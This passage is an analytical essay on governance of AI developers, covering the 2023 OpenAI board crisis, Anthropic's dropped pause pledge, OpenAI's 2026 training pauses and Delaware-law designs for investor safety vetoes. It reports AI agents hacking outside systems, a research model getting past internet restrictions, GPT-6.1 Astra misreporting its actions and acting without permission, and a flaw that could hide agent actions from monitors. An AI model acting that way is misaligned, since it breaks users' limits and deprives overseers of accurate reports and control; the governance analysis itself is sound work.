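The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it, and gave no example. The next day Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the decision was not a response to the company's safety practices. Shear also denied that the board had dismissed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. In March 2024 the law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

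Fried and Reiter nevertheless describe the dismissal as "apparently in part for safety-related reasons". Toner lent this some support in 2024, when she said Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety procedures. Lightcap and Shear were trying to calm a company in crisis, and Toner was defending a decision that had led to her losing her board seat, so none of them was a neutral witness.

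These accounts are partly compatible. Part-time directors depend on executives to tell them about dangers, so directors who no longer believe a chief executive have a safety problem even if they don't object to any current model. Safety would then be one reason for wanting an honest chief executive, but not the immediate cause of the dismissal.

The crisis is good evidence that a guardian body may be unable to replace a popular chief executive when staff and the main funder object. It is weaker evidence about a safety veto, because the directors did not publicly order anyone to delay a model. If they had published alarming test results and held back one model, far fewer employees might have threatened to leave, and Microsoft might have found it embarrassing to hire them.

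### Anthropic's changed pause pledge

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy and pledged to pause development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe. The company was then worth around $4 billion, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Anthropic removed the pledge in February 2026. It raised $30 billion that same month at a valuation of $380 billion, according to itbb's *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. That valuation was about 95 times the 2023 figure.

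Anthropic replaced the pledge with a roadmap of safety goals that it calls ambitious but nonbinding, along with regular risk reports and, in some cases, reviews by outside experts. The news site Semafor reported that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The old policy let Anthropic's board approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees could object to a change but not veto it, and their appointees did not yet hold most of the board seats. Anthropic could withdraw its pledge about how it would use its own authority, and customers and the public could not enforce that pledge.

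itbb argues that Anthropic weakened its policy in steps and that each step came at a higher valuation. SaferAI, an organisation that grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 after the company replaced some numerical limits with vaguer ones, and to 1.7 a year later. But Anthropic's valuation was rising so quickly that almost any change would have come at a higher one. The timing alone cannot show that investors asked for the change, or even that Anthropic made it with them in mind.

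Competition explains the new wording more directly, since a company that pauses alone may lose customers without making the industry much safer. But investors could also have influenced it. Those who buy in at a $380 billion valuation expect Anthropic to keep up with its rivals, and executives can anticipate this without being told. A draft of the policy that investors had seen, or a financing document that mentioned the pledge, would be better evidence of their influence.

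Anthropic did hold back a model after the change. Its trustees reportedly encouraged a limited release of Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, so that only selected organisations could use it at first. This is a rare sign of the trust taking part in a release decision. However, the trustees were advising, and executives may already have preferred a limited release. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to limit access, because a customer who used Mythos to attack someone could have exposed the company to lawsuits and regulation.

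In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks after its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The company was no longer bound by its pledge, so the pause was voluntary, and it was much narrower than the halt in development that the pledge had described. Investors bought $81.3 billion of its stock that November.

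### OpenAI stops and restarts training

OpenAI made four similar decisions in the second half of 2026.

| What OpenAI stopped | Why | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Its agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and a new model, Astra, might be able to carry out critical cyberattacks | Resumed after two weeks |
| Its largest planned training run | The same two reasons | Began again on 28 August |
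| Training of its most capable models | In September a research model got past internet restrictions and used an outside chatbot | Resumed on 1 October, after 11 days |
| The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | In tests the model misreported its actions and sometimes acted without permission | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. This stage of training can be dangerous even before the model's release because the model may be using software tools while it learns. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the August slowdown might be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over cyber risks.

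OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company's new security measures caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but does not give a total cost. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that the computing power used to investigate the hack cost between $4 million and $15 million. Even the higher figure is about 0.01% of the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in March.

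The continuing costs are larger. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it covers. If OpenAI spent $1 billion running models under this monitoring, the monitoring would cost another $200 million. Because that spending adds no capability, it measures willingness to pay for safety better than a brief pause does.

The two training pauses, both in the third quarter, did not visibly hurt OpenAI's sales. Its revenue grew by about 50% from the second quarter to the third, according to a CNBC report cited in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. Customers could still use existing models, and any sales lost to slower training would come later.

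Investors may also have wanted these pauses, because a model that breaks into other companies' computers can bring lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers. OpenAI eventually told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. When a pause protects both the company's value and the public, it reveals little about which one executives would choose if the two conflicted.

OpenAI promised in September to restart training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed these before restarting. OpenAI said none of the routes was trivially easy to use without its monitors detecting it.

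That was a substantial check, but OpenAI carried it out and judged the result itself. In an earlier review, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several vulnerabilities, one of which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether training resumed because the danger had passed or because OpenAI was unwilling to wait.

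### The shelved model

The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is a harder test, because OpenAI had a finished model and a release date. According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It was more persistent in finishing tasks, but also more likely to go beyond what users had authorised. Anthropic launched a competing model, Sonnet 5.5, on the day news of the decision broke.

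These flaws were bad for business as well as safety, because a company that asks a model to repair its software needs an accurate account of what the model changed. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* adds that OpenAI kept the underlying model for further training, which means it did not lose everything it had spent.

OpenAI was also under political and legal pressure. Its president, Greg Brockman, was due at a White House meeting on AI the next day, and a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents was scheduled for later that week. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without additional safeguards, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). The week before, Australia's prime minister had revealed that an OpenAI agent had breached at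 least one government website, and OpenAI apologised the day after announcing its decision. Even executives who cared only about profit would have found it difficult that week to defend releasing a model that sometimes ignored its users' limits.

About seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the release came just days before Anthropic's stock market debut. If GPT-6.1 would otherwise have appeared in mid-October, OpenAI's customers waited about a month for an improved model. That delay had a real cost in such a competitive market, but a far smaller one than abandoning a model that could not be fixed.

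### What investors did afterwards

OpenAI was looking for new investors while it made these decisions. It first sought a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public* (Raj, 2026), but settled for $1.25 trillion after some investors resisted. By mid-November it had reportedly raised $15 billion, half of its original target.

In *Why is OpenAI lowering its valuation to $1.25 trn*, Rai (2026) attributes the cut to falling technology stocks and investors' doubts that huge spending on data centres would pay off. Some investors had already committed so much to AI companies that they were reluctant to add more, and others wanted to see how Anthropic priced its shares first. A lower valuation is also roughly what one would expect if investors had disliked the pauses, but Rai does not list the pauses or the shelved model among the causes.

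Potential buyers also lowered the valuation they were discussing for Anthropic, from $1.5 trillion to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion by the time OpenAI received its first $11 billion, according to Hindustan Times. That is a fall of 13% to 20%, compared with 11% at OpenAI. Both companies had paused some training, and both chief executives had called for slower progress. A general dislike of caution could therefore explain both falls, but a fall across the whole sector is the simpler explanation.

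Anthropic's price then recovered. Its shares sold at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, counting employees' options and restricted shares, and opened 34% higher on the first day of trading. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors might pay less for the stock because a public benefit corporation must consider more than their returns. Any such discount was too small to prevent the largest share sale on record. Buyers may have accepted the safety commitments or expected them to cost very little.

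OpenAI's decision not to list its shares in 2026 affected existing investors more directly, because they must wait longer for an easy way to sell. Altman gave safety as the reason and said "we don't feel pressure on that", according to The Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Rules Out OpenAI IPO in 2026* (2026).

But OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had already told employees in August that it would be a public company in 2027, while leaving open an earlier date if business improved. Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an 'ill-advised moment' for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026) reports that she said the $122 billion from March gave the company flexibility. Her remarks make it harder to treat the postponement as a sacrifice for safety, and suggest that plenty of private money makes it easier for a developer to wait.

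### Who ordered the pauses

OpenAI's executives announced and explained the pauses. In its August account, the company did not mention its investors or the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt releases. It did describe a power to pause activity held much lower in the company, by the safety, security and research teams. The monitoring system alerts these teams when it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

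That arrangement gives employees real authority over part of the training process, and it may work faster than any board. But executives created it and could presumably change it. It also covers only individual incidents, and people with more to lose would still decide whether to abandon a valuable model.

The committee may have pressed for the pauses in private, or executives may have acted early because they knew it could intervene. Either would count in the committee's favour. It is equally possible that the committee learned of the decisions after executives had made them. Board minutes could show which happened, but OpenAI has not published them. Investors' role is also uncertain, because they could have supported a pause or complained about one without leaving a public record.

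Announced pauses are also a biased sample, because developers have much more reason to publicise a model they held back than a warning they overruled. The public learned of Microsoft's early test of GPT-4 in India only later, from journalists and a former employee. Commercial pressure may have prevailed in other cases that nobody outside the company found out about.

The two kinds of case are also hard to compare because in 2023 directors acted against the chief executive, who won, while in 2026 the chief executives supported the pauses. No guardian body is yet publicly known to have ordered a developer to withhold a profitable model that its executives wanted to release.

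### Amodei's listing-day promise

When Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its AI systems were safe and would remain under human control. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote in a message quoted by Hindustan Times. He argued that the listing strengthened the company's resolve by putting it in a better financial position.

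thezvi reads the prospectus as more guarded. Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators on its own, but it thinks other measures to slow AI development must apply across the industry. thezvi adds that Anthropic's main business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if that fails. He thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

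Amodei's promise and the prospectus can be compatible, because Anthropic could refuse to release a model it considers unsafe and still develop safe ones as fast as its rivals do. They would conflict if Anthropic could not make its next model safe for a year and a competitor went ahead anyway. The promise would then require Anthropic to wait, but its business plan implies that it might not survive the delay.

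Neither document shows which would prevail. Lawyers write prospectuses to warn investors about everything that could go wrong, so this one may exaggerate how badly Anthropic would do if it waited. But a company can be sued for misleading statements in a prospectus, so it describes its plans more carefully there than in a celebratory message. Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause was also unequivocal, but it lasted less than two and a half years.

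Anthropic can probably afford to keep the new promise for some time. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and expected about $79.4 billion from the listing, or roughly $211 billion in total. thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal estimate that Anthropic's cloud computing contracts will cost around $450 billion over seven to ten years. Spread evenly, that is $45 billion to $64 billion a year, so the cash would cover more than three years of payments even if Anthropic sold nothing. thezvi's own estimate for all computing commitments is higher, at about $800 billion, and the cash would then last about two to two and a half years. Salaries and other costs would shorten both periods, but Anthropic could keep selling its existing models during a pause in training.

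The founders can outvote shareholders who want a faster release, but they also have a personal financial incentive to avoid delays. At the opening price of $111.50, each founder's roughly 240 million shares were worth about $27 billion, so a delay that cut the share price by 10% would cost each of them about $2.7 billion on paper. They have pledged to give most of that stock away, so most of the loss would fall on the causes they want to support.

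## Whether investors may hold a safety veto, and whether they should

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training in 2026, and no investor is known to have had the power to order either pause. An investor who wanted that power would have to negotiate for it. Delaware law probably lets a company grant it, but scholars and investor groups disagree about whether giving investors more power would make AI safer.

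### Vetoes in the charter and vetoes by contract

Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law lets a company's charter limit the board's authority to manage the business. The legal scholar Gad Weiss notes in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that start-up charters have long given investors vetoes over matters such as dividends and share buybacks. A charter could include a safety veto in the same way. But charters are public, and changing one usually takes a shareholder vote, so founders and investors often prefer a private agreement.

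When the investment banker Ken Moelis took his bank public in 2014, he held 96.8% of the votes and also signed an agreement of that kind, which required his consent for major decisions, according to InvestmentNews' *Delaware court kills pension fund's nine-year challenge to Moelis & Company control* (2026). A pension fund bought shares in November 2014 and sued in March 2023. In February 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate cases, held that the consent rights were void under section 141(a), according to Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Controversial Moelis Decision*.

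Delaware's Supreme Court reversed that ruling in January 2026 without deciding whether the consent rights were lawful. The lawyers O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026) explain that such a right is void only if the company had no lawful way to grant it. The charter could have given Moelis much the same powers, so his rights were at most voidable and a challenge to them could come too late. The fund had waited almost nine years, and the comparable time limit was three years. In *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (2026), the law firm Cooley expects the decision to make similar challenges harder.

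The legislature had already responded to the 2024 ruling by adding section 122(18) to the corporation law. The section lets a company promise its shareholders to obtain "the approval or consent of 1 or more persons or bodies" before taking listed actions. That wording does not seem to require the approving body to own shares. An investor could therefore ask a developer to promise not to release any model without an outside evaluator's consent. The Supreme Court did not rule on the new section either, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026), so its limits remain untested.

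Fiduciary duties limit such a contract, because directors owe them both when they sign it and when they carry it out. Weiss notes that a profit-minded shareholder might argue that the directors should have broken the contract and released the model. He doubts the argument would often succeed, because courts defer to informed directors who have no conflict of interest. The directors of a public benefit corporation would have a further defence, since the law requires them to consider people their company might harm.

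An investor might also struggle to enforce the veto. If a developer ignored it and the release raised the developer's share price, the investor would have made money and could hardly claim damages for a financial loss. The veto would be much stronger if the contract entitled the investor to a court order blocking the release.

A veto in the charter is harder to remove, especially if it belongs to a separate class of stock, because a company generally cannot take away a class's special rights without that class's consent. *AI Governance*, an essay by the venture fund Variant, recommends this structure for that reason, though Variant has a business interest in such terms. A developer could still try to escape a badly drafted safety veto by moving its incorporation to another state. In 2024 the Court of Chancery let the advertising company The Trade Desk move its incorporation to Nevada on a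 simple majority vote, because the two-thirds requirement in its charter did not mention such a move.

### When the holder of a veto owes duties to others

Shareholders can generally use their votes and vetoes in their own interest. A controlling shareholder has less freedom, because it owes fiduciary duties to the company and the other shareholders when it uses its control.

An investor in the software company Basho Technologies had a veto over new financing and used it to block other offers until Basho was so short of cash that it had to accept the investor's own terms. In a 2018 case, the Court of Chancery held that the investor became a controller by using the veto to leave Basho without alternatives, and that having the veto was not enough on its own.

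Delaware narrowed its definition of a controlling shareholder in 2025. An investor now qualifies if it has a majority of the votes, can choose a majority of the directors, or has both a third of the votes or more and the power to exercise managerial authority. Under this definition, Amazon could hold a veto over Anthropic's releases without becoming a controlling shareholder, because its stock has no vote in director elections. That might make Amazon more willing to accept a veto, but Anthropic's other shareholders would have less protection if Amazon misused it.

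An investor that acts through a director faces different rules. Trados, a translation software company, was sold in 2005 for $60 million. Managers received $7.8 million under a bonus plan, preferred shareholders $52.2 million and common shareholders nothing. Most of the directors had ties to the preferred shareholders. In 2013 the Court of Chancery explained that the special rights of preferred stock are contractual, and that directors should otherwise seek the greatest long-term value for common shareholders. It found that the directors had not dealt fairly with the common shareholders but owed them no damages, because the common stock had been worthless before the sale.

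After *Trados*, an investor's nominee on a developer's board would have to justify opposing a release in terms of the company's interests or, if the developer is a public benefit corporation, the wider balance of interests its directors must consider. An investor using its veto as a shareholder would not need that justification, whether it acted for safety or for another reason.

### Who can sue over the public benefit

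A public benefit corporation's shareholders can sue if its directors neglect their duty to balance profit with other interests. In an unlisted company, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, they must together own 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. People harmed by a model cannot sue under this rule unless they own enough stock.

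Listing made such a lawsuit far easier to bring against Anthropic. At the offer price, 2% of its stock was worth about $22 billion, while $2 million bought roughly 24,100 shares. The threshold is based on shares rather than votes, so Amazon should be able to sue even though it cannot elect a director. OpenAI is still unlisted, and 2% of the company is worth $25 billion at its latest valuation.

Winning such a suit would be much harder. The directors meet their duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved it. Directors who read a worrying safety report, discussed it and released the model anyway would probably pass that test. According to Variant, shareholders have sued four publicly traded Delaware public benefit corporations, but never over this duty. Variant also reports that a court could only order the company to change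 course and could not award money.

### Three ways to write a safety veto

The designs in the table are illustrations based on terms that investors already use.

| Design | Trigger | Who verifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Protective provision on training or release | A test finds that the model has reached a listed level of danger | An evaluator named in the agreement |
| Funding released after an outside evaluation | The evaluator reports its results | The evaluator, paid in advance by both sides |
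| Special share held by a monitor | The company seeks to train or release a model covered by the charter | The monitor's own experts, who have a right to see the test results |

A *protective provision* should refer to a particular evaluation, because "unsafe" is too vague for a court to apply. Variant also warns against settling for a right to be consulted, since the board can listen and then release the model anyway. Someone must also be able to check that the right works. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should name who can stop a model and show that this person has either used the power or tested it under independent observation.

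A safety veto should only let its holder block dangerous actions. A veto over all "safety matters" could also block safety measures, as Weiss shows with an imaginary company worth $100 million. Two shareholders each own half and can each veto safety decisions. A proposed safety feature would benefit the public and has a 50% chance of raising the company's value to $120 million and a 50% chance of lowering it to $90 million, an expected gain of $5 million. But one shareholder's payout is capped at $50 million. That shareholder would gain nothing if the feature succeeded and lose $5 million if it failed, and so has a financial reason to veto it.

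Investors could also use the veto for commercial advantage, by delaying a competitor's model or offering consent in return for cheaper shares. The agreement could limit both abuses by ending the veto after a set period unless the evaluator confirmed the danger.

*Conditional funding* would give an investor influence without a permanent veto. Suppose an investor agrees to provide $10 billion and holds back $2 billion until an evaluator has examined the next model. If the money depends on a good result, the developer has a reason to choose easy tests or pressure the evaluator. It would be safer to release the money once the evaluator finishes, whatever the result, as long as the developer delays any model that fails.

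This arrangement works only if the developer needs that investor's money. If another investor would provide the $2 billion on the same terms, losing the first investor's money would not hurt the developer. Investors could also use the same method to speed up a release.

A *special share* would give the veto to a monitor with no claim on profits. McDonnell and Rozenshtein propose that the government appoint one or a few directors at AI companies. They compare this to a "golden share" for bank regulators, which carries special powers over a company without a matching financial stake. They also suggest that AI safety organisations could appoint directors. A monitor might demand far more caution than the public would want, or might approve everything because it had no financial reason to investigate. How the monitor is chosen and replaced would matter as much as the power itself.

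No published terms at OpenAI or Anthropic give an outside, profit-seeking investor an enforceable right to stop a model's training or release. The closest case is the OpenAI Foundation, a large shareholder whose safety committee can halt releases, but it is a nonprofit. Many investor agreements are private, so an investor elsewhere may have such a right.

One discouraging precedent comes from the sale of a whole company. According to Variant, when Google bought the AI laboratory DeepMind, its founders were promised an independent ethics board. The board met once before Google replaced it.

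### Weiss's doubts about formal control

Weiss uses the term "aligned structuring" for attempts to divide a company's control and profits so that the public interest comes first. He accepts that law and contract allow many such arrangements but doubts that they reliably make companies safer.

His main argument is that money, computing power and expertise can matter more than votes. Investors can push even a perfectly public-spirited guardian into a worse decision. Suppose a start-up's product is worth 5 to society, and a safety feature would raise that to 15. The only investor threatens to withdraw unless the company releases the product at once. The guardian will release it without the feature, because 5 is better than the zero society would get if the company closed. If the product is instead worth −5 without the feature and 5 with it, the guardian will let the company close, and society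 loses the 5 it could have had.

Weiss therefore asks who is most indispensable to a company's survival. In the earlier release example, investors could pay a founder who cared only partly about the harm, whereas the guardian in Weiss's example cares fully about the public and still gives in, because refusing would destroy something useful.

Weiss also separates mistakes caused by conflicts of interest from those caused by lack of knowledge. A guardian without shares has fewer conflicts than a founder, but usually knows less about the technology. The guardian may block a safe product because the founder's reassurances look self-interested. He thinks founders could sometimes make better safety decisions than guardians when the danger is technically hard to understand.

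Protecting the public interest this way also has costs. Investors who cannot control a sale may pay less for their shares, and founders may work less hard if someone can replace them on debatable safety grounds. Weiss concludes that governments should not treat these structures as a standard for all AI companies.

Weiss's examples fit a cash-strapped start-up better than a developer with more than $100 billion. A company that can wait does not have to choose between immediate release and closure. An outside evaluator could also reduce the guardian's lack of knowledge, if the developer gave the evaluator full access. Weiss's argument is therefore weaker against a narrow veto at a rich developer than against a guardian that runs a small one.

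### Fried and Reiter's case for removable guardians

Critics usually fear that guardians will do too little. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also do too much, because they answer to nobody and gain nothing from the company's success. Such guardians can harm investors and their own mission at the same time.

They named this danger after Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it agreed that independent directors could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 those directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Several American states sold their Unilever investments, and the directors and Unilever went to court. In 2022, against the directors' wishes, Unilever gave the licensee what it needed to sell the ice cream indefinitely in Israel and the territories it controls.

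Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in the OpenAI crisis of 2023. Safety-minded researchers later left to found competing companies, and OpenAI may have become less safe as a result. They argue that its 2025 restructuring did little to prevent a repeat, because the Foundation's directors can still override investors.

They prefer Anthropic's design because a large enough majority of shareholders can dissolve its trust. They call this power a "kill switch" and expect it to discourage the trustees from extreme action. But outside investors now need the founders' support to use it, so it protects them only when the founders agree that the trustees have gone too far.

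The evidence is thin, since Fried and Reiter identify only three companies with such guardians. For about two decades, Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's directors settled their disputes in private. Fried and Reiter list the resignation of Unilever's chief executive and billions in lost market value among the consequences of the dispute, but some of this harm may also have had other causes. The company's failed £50 billion bid for a healthcare business in early 2022 had also angered shareholders.

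Variant instead concludes from the Ben & Jerry's case that the veto was sound but its holders were too easy to remove. In late 2025 the brand's owner, a newly independent ice-cream company, decided that the directors no longer qualified for their positions and removed them. But Unilever overrode the directors in 2022, which suggests that the veto was also weaker than Variant claims. Still, a right to dismiss veto holders can discourage them from wise uses of their power as well as reckless ones.

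Evidence from foundation-owned companies is more favourable to guardians. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, for example, owns about 28% of the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk but has 77% of the votes. McDonnell and Rozenshtein report that companies owned by foundations generally perform about as well as comparable ones and often take somewhat less risk. These foundations usually have a large financial stake, though, so these results may not apply to guardians without one.

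### Open MIC's case for shareholder power

Open MIC, an advocacy group that works with shareholders of technology companies, worries more about founders than about guardians. Open MIC's *The Case Against Multi-Class Share Structures for AI* (2026) argues that stock with extra votes removes an important check on people who control a powerful technology. Before SpaceX went public, Reuters reported that nobody could dismiss Elon Musk as chief executive without his consent. Open MIC calls such leaders "founder kings" and says founder-controlled social media companies have already caused harm and performed badly for investors.

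Outside shareholders can do little at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of the stock but has most of the votes. According to Variant, a majority of the other shareholders who voted in 2024 wanted to give the lead independent director more power over the board's agenda, but Zuckerberg's votes defeated the proposal. It would have given someone other than the founder more say over what the board discussed, though it did not concern the safety of a particular AI model.

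Shareholders with equal votes could replace directors who hid a danger or ignored repeated accidents. Shareholders also have different interests, so a pension fund with shares across the economy might see a risk that a founder dismissed. Open MIC urged investors to act before AI companies went public, when they would have the most bargaining power. Six months later, investors bought a record amount of Anthropic's stock even though its founders kept 50.1% of the general vote. They either found the founders' control acceptable or wanted the shares enough to overlook it.

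Open MIC makes a stronger case for accountability than for a safety veto. Equal voting rights would let shareholders remove a reckless founder, but also a cautious one whose delays had cost them money.

### Amoral drift

*Amoral drift* is the tendency of a company with social aims to move toward profit even when many of the people involved care about those aims. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the phrase in work on shareholders and takeovers. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review's survey *Developments in the Law*, discusses the idea in relation to Anthropic and OpenAI.

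The release example shows how a takeover could cause this drift. Release earns an extra 30 and harms outsiders by 60. Suppose a bidder offers a cautious developer's shareholders the extra 30 so that it can buy the company and release its model. Someone with 0.1% of the stock gains 0.03 by selling. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that this sale decides the outcome, the shareholder's expected contribution to the harm is 0.006. Even someone who cares as much about the victims as about money would sell. If all the shareholders reason this way, the bid succeeds.

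A vote on the release itself might end differently. A shareholder who imagined casting the deciding vote would compare a gain of 0.03 with the full harm of 60, and even slight concern for the victims would lead them to oppose the release. Hart and Zingales therefore favour letting shareholders vote on company policy, and their reasoning gives Open MIC some support.

It also exposes a weakness in Open MIC's position. Ordinary voting rights mostly let shareholders choose directors and approve sales, and many funds judge those choices by their effect on the share price. Making all votes equal could speed up the drift unless shareholders could also vote on safety decisions. But a vote of all shareholders would be too slow for most releases, and few shareholders would understand the test results.

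Gradual drift from the mission is a more direct challenge to Fried and Reiter's argument. They worry about a sudden conflict between guardians and investors, but drift can happen without any conflict, as guardians accept one reasonable compromise after another until little of the mission remains. A kill switch would help prevent a sudden conflict but could make drift more likely, because guardians would know that they might lose their positions if they resisted.

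### Where the arguments part

Much of the disagreement is about whose mistakes would do more damage. In the release example, wrongly delaying a low-risk model causes a loss of 20, and wrongly releasing a high-risk one causes a loss of 30. A veto holder who cared equally about everyone should stop the release if the chance that the model is high-risk is above 40%. If the harm from a high-risk model were 600 instead of 60, wrongly releasing it would cause a loss of 570, and the threshold would fall to about 3%. It would then be worth delaying many low-risk models to prevent one disaster.

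Fried and Reiter could reply that stopping a release may also create danger. If the veto drove researchers to a less careful rival, and this caused harm of 200, the threshold in the disaster example would rise from about 3% to 37%. Someone who shares their view of the OpenAI crisis should therefore want much stronger evidence before using a veto than someone who expects the researchers to stay.

The case for giving investors the veto also depends on whether they would take the harm from a catastrophe into account. They may take lawsuits and lost customers seriously, and Open MIC's social media examples involve such problems. But because of limited liability, investors would not have to pay for most of the damage from the worst disasters. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that capital "can price the risk, but more often prices the speed". Even a widely diversified investor would consider only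 the damage to its own holdings.

A monitor could use a veto for the public's benefit even if investors would not. But a veto can only prevent an action, so its holder could not order the developer to repair the model or pay for more safety research. A veto over release would also not prevent harm during training or harm from a model already in use.

Guardians who choose the directors can do more, because the board can order those things, but they can also do more damage. OpenAI's directors caused the 2023 crisis by dismissing the chief executive, which a narrow veto over releases would not have empowered them to do. The Ben & Jerry's directors tried to withdraw a product from a market where it already had customers. Stopping a model before its release might provoke less opposition, since customers would not yet depend on it.

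A contract under section 122(18) could go further and require a developer to act, for example by withdrawing a model after a serious accident. Weiss cites scholars who think the section lets directors transfer nearly all their powers to particular shareholders. But a contract that let an investor order a withdrawal might also let it order a release, unless the parties listed exactly what the investor could demand.
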